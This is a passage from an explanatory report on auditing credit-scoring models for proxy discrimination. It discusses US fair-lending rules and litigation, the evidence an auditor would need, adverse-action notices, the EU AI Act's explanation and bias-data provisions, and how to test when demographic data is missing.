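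State law may also apply. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which says that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable. It covers practices that unjustifiably harm a group even when less harmful options are available, and it argues that federal agencies cannot rewrite laws that Congress passed. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it warns lenders in those states that the attorneys general are still prepared to bring cases.

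The courts may yet restore the federal effects test. A pending case in Washington, D.C., seeks to strike down the new rule, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer law organisation that opposes the change. NCLC represents the plaintiffs in a second case, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

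### What an inspector would have to show

An auditor who wants to help a court needs different evidence for each kind of claim:

| Claim | What the auditor must establish | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination through a proxy (Britain and the EU) | A near-perfect link to the attribute, a reason for the link, and a significant influence on the decision | Data on group membership, background knowledge, and the model's response to edited applications |
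| Indirect discrimination or disparate impact | Harm to a group, a weak justification, or a less harmful way to meet the same need | Outcomes by group, the lender's stated purpose, and the performance of alternative models |
| Intentional use of a proxy (US credit rules) | A decision by someone to favour or disfavour a group | Emails, design documents and records of why developers chose each feature |

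Examining the model is most useful for showing influence. Weerts and colleagues note that edited applications can also show it if the suspected proxy is a single feature such as postcode. This is harder with photographs, because an auditor testing whether a model uses skin colour would need pictures that differ only in skin colour.

For the use of a proxy to be discrimination, the protected trait's influence has to be part of the reason for the decision, not just part of the events that led to it. In one British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her if she had been a man, but the tribunal found that the reason was the breakup. It is not clear how a court would separate reasons from other causes inside a model, where every input that changes the score is equally part of the calculation.

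For indirect discrimination, searching for alternatives to a model can matter more than inspecting it. In Alcarva's study of a digital lender, for example, reweighing the training data made approval rates much more equal and barely reduced accuracy. A lender that knew of such an option would find it harder to argue that it needed the original model.

### Reasons owed to people who are refused

A person refused credit seldom has access to any of this evidence. Under the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, American lenders must notify applicants of a refusal and either give the main specific reasons or tell them how to get them. But the official commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can write "length of residence," for example, without saying whether the period was too short. Similarly, a notice that mentioned an applicant's location would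 not tell them whether it had acted as a proxy for race.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. As adopted, the Act would apply this right and most of the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending.

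An explanation of one decision is a weak way to find a proxy under either system. People may not recognise a proxy until they learn what it stands for, as in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment. An applicant told that her postcode counted against her would also need to know who lives there and how the lender treated other applicants.

### Testing without the data

Testing for proxies usually requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many organisations don't have that information. A lender without data on race could not tell the two cities in the table apart, because it would see only the last column, where southerners repay less often in both cities.

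Some organisations are not allowed to collect the data. American credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race, sex, religion or national origin, with exceptions such as the monitoring of mortgage lending and voluntary self-tests. Asking can also create legal risk, because the CFPB treats an unauthorised question about marital status, age or income from public assistance as direct evidence that the lender may have considered it. In May 2026, the bureau also stopped requiring lenders to report prices and reasons for refusal on small-business loans, or to break race and ethnicity down into detailed categories. An auditor using those records could not check whether lenders charge one group more, or whether outcomes differ between groups within a broad category.

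European data protection law restricts the processing of information on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, who may process such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They have to restrict access, may not pass the data on to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Commission's 2025 proposal would extend the exception to other AI systems. But the exception does not require customers to provide the data, and people may be reluctant to tell a lender their religion.

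Lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses. A few commenters on the new credit rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep doing this to check their own compliance. The method is particularly awkward for testing postcodes, because the address is part of the estimate. If an auditor guessed each borrower's group from postcode alone, every northerner would count as A and every southerner as B. There would be no southerners in A to compare with northerners in A, so the test could not separate postcode from group. Surnames help, but the more the estimate relies on the address, the less an auditor can learn from the comparison.

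An outside body that already holds the missing data can sometimes provide it, as the Dutch statistics office did for the student-finance agency DUO. The office released only group totals, which can support a claim of indirect discrimination but cannot show why any particular student was selected.
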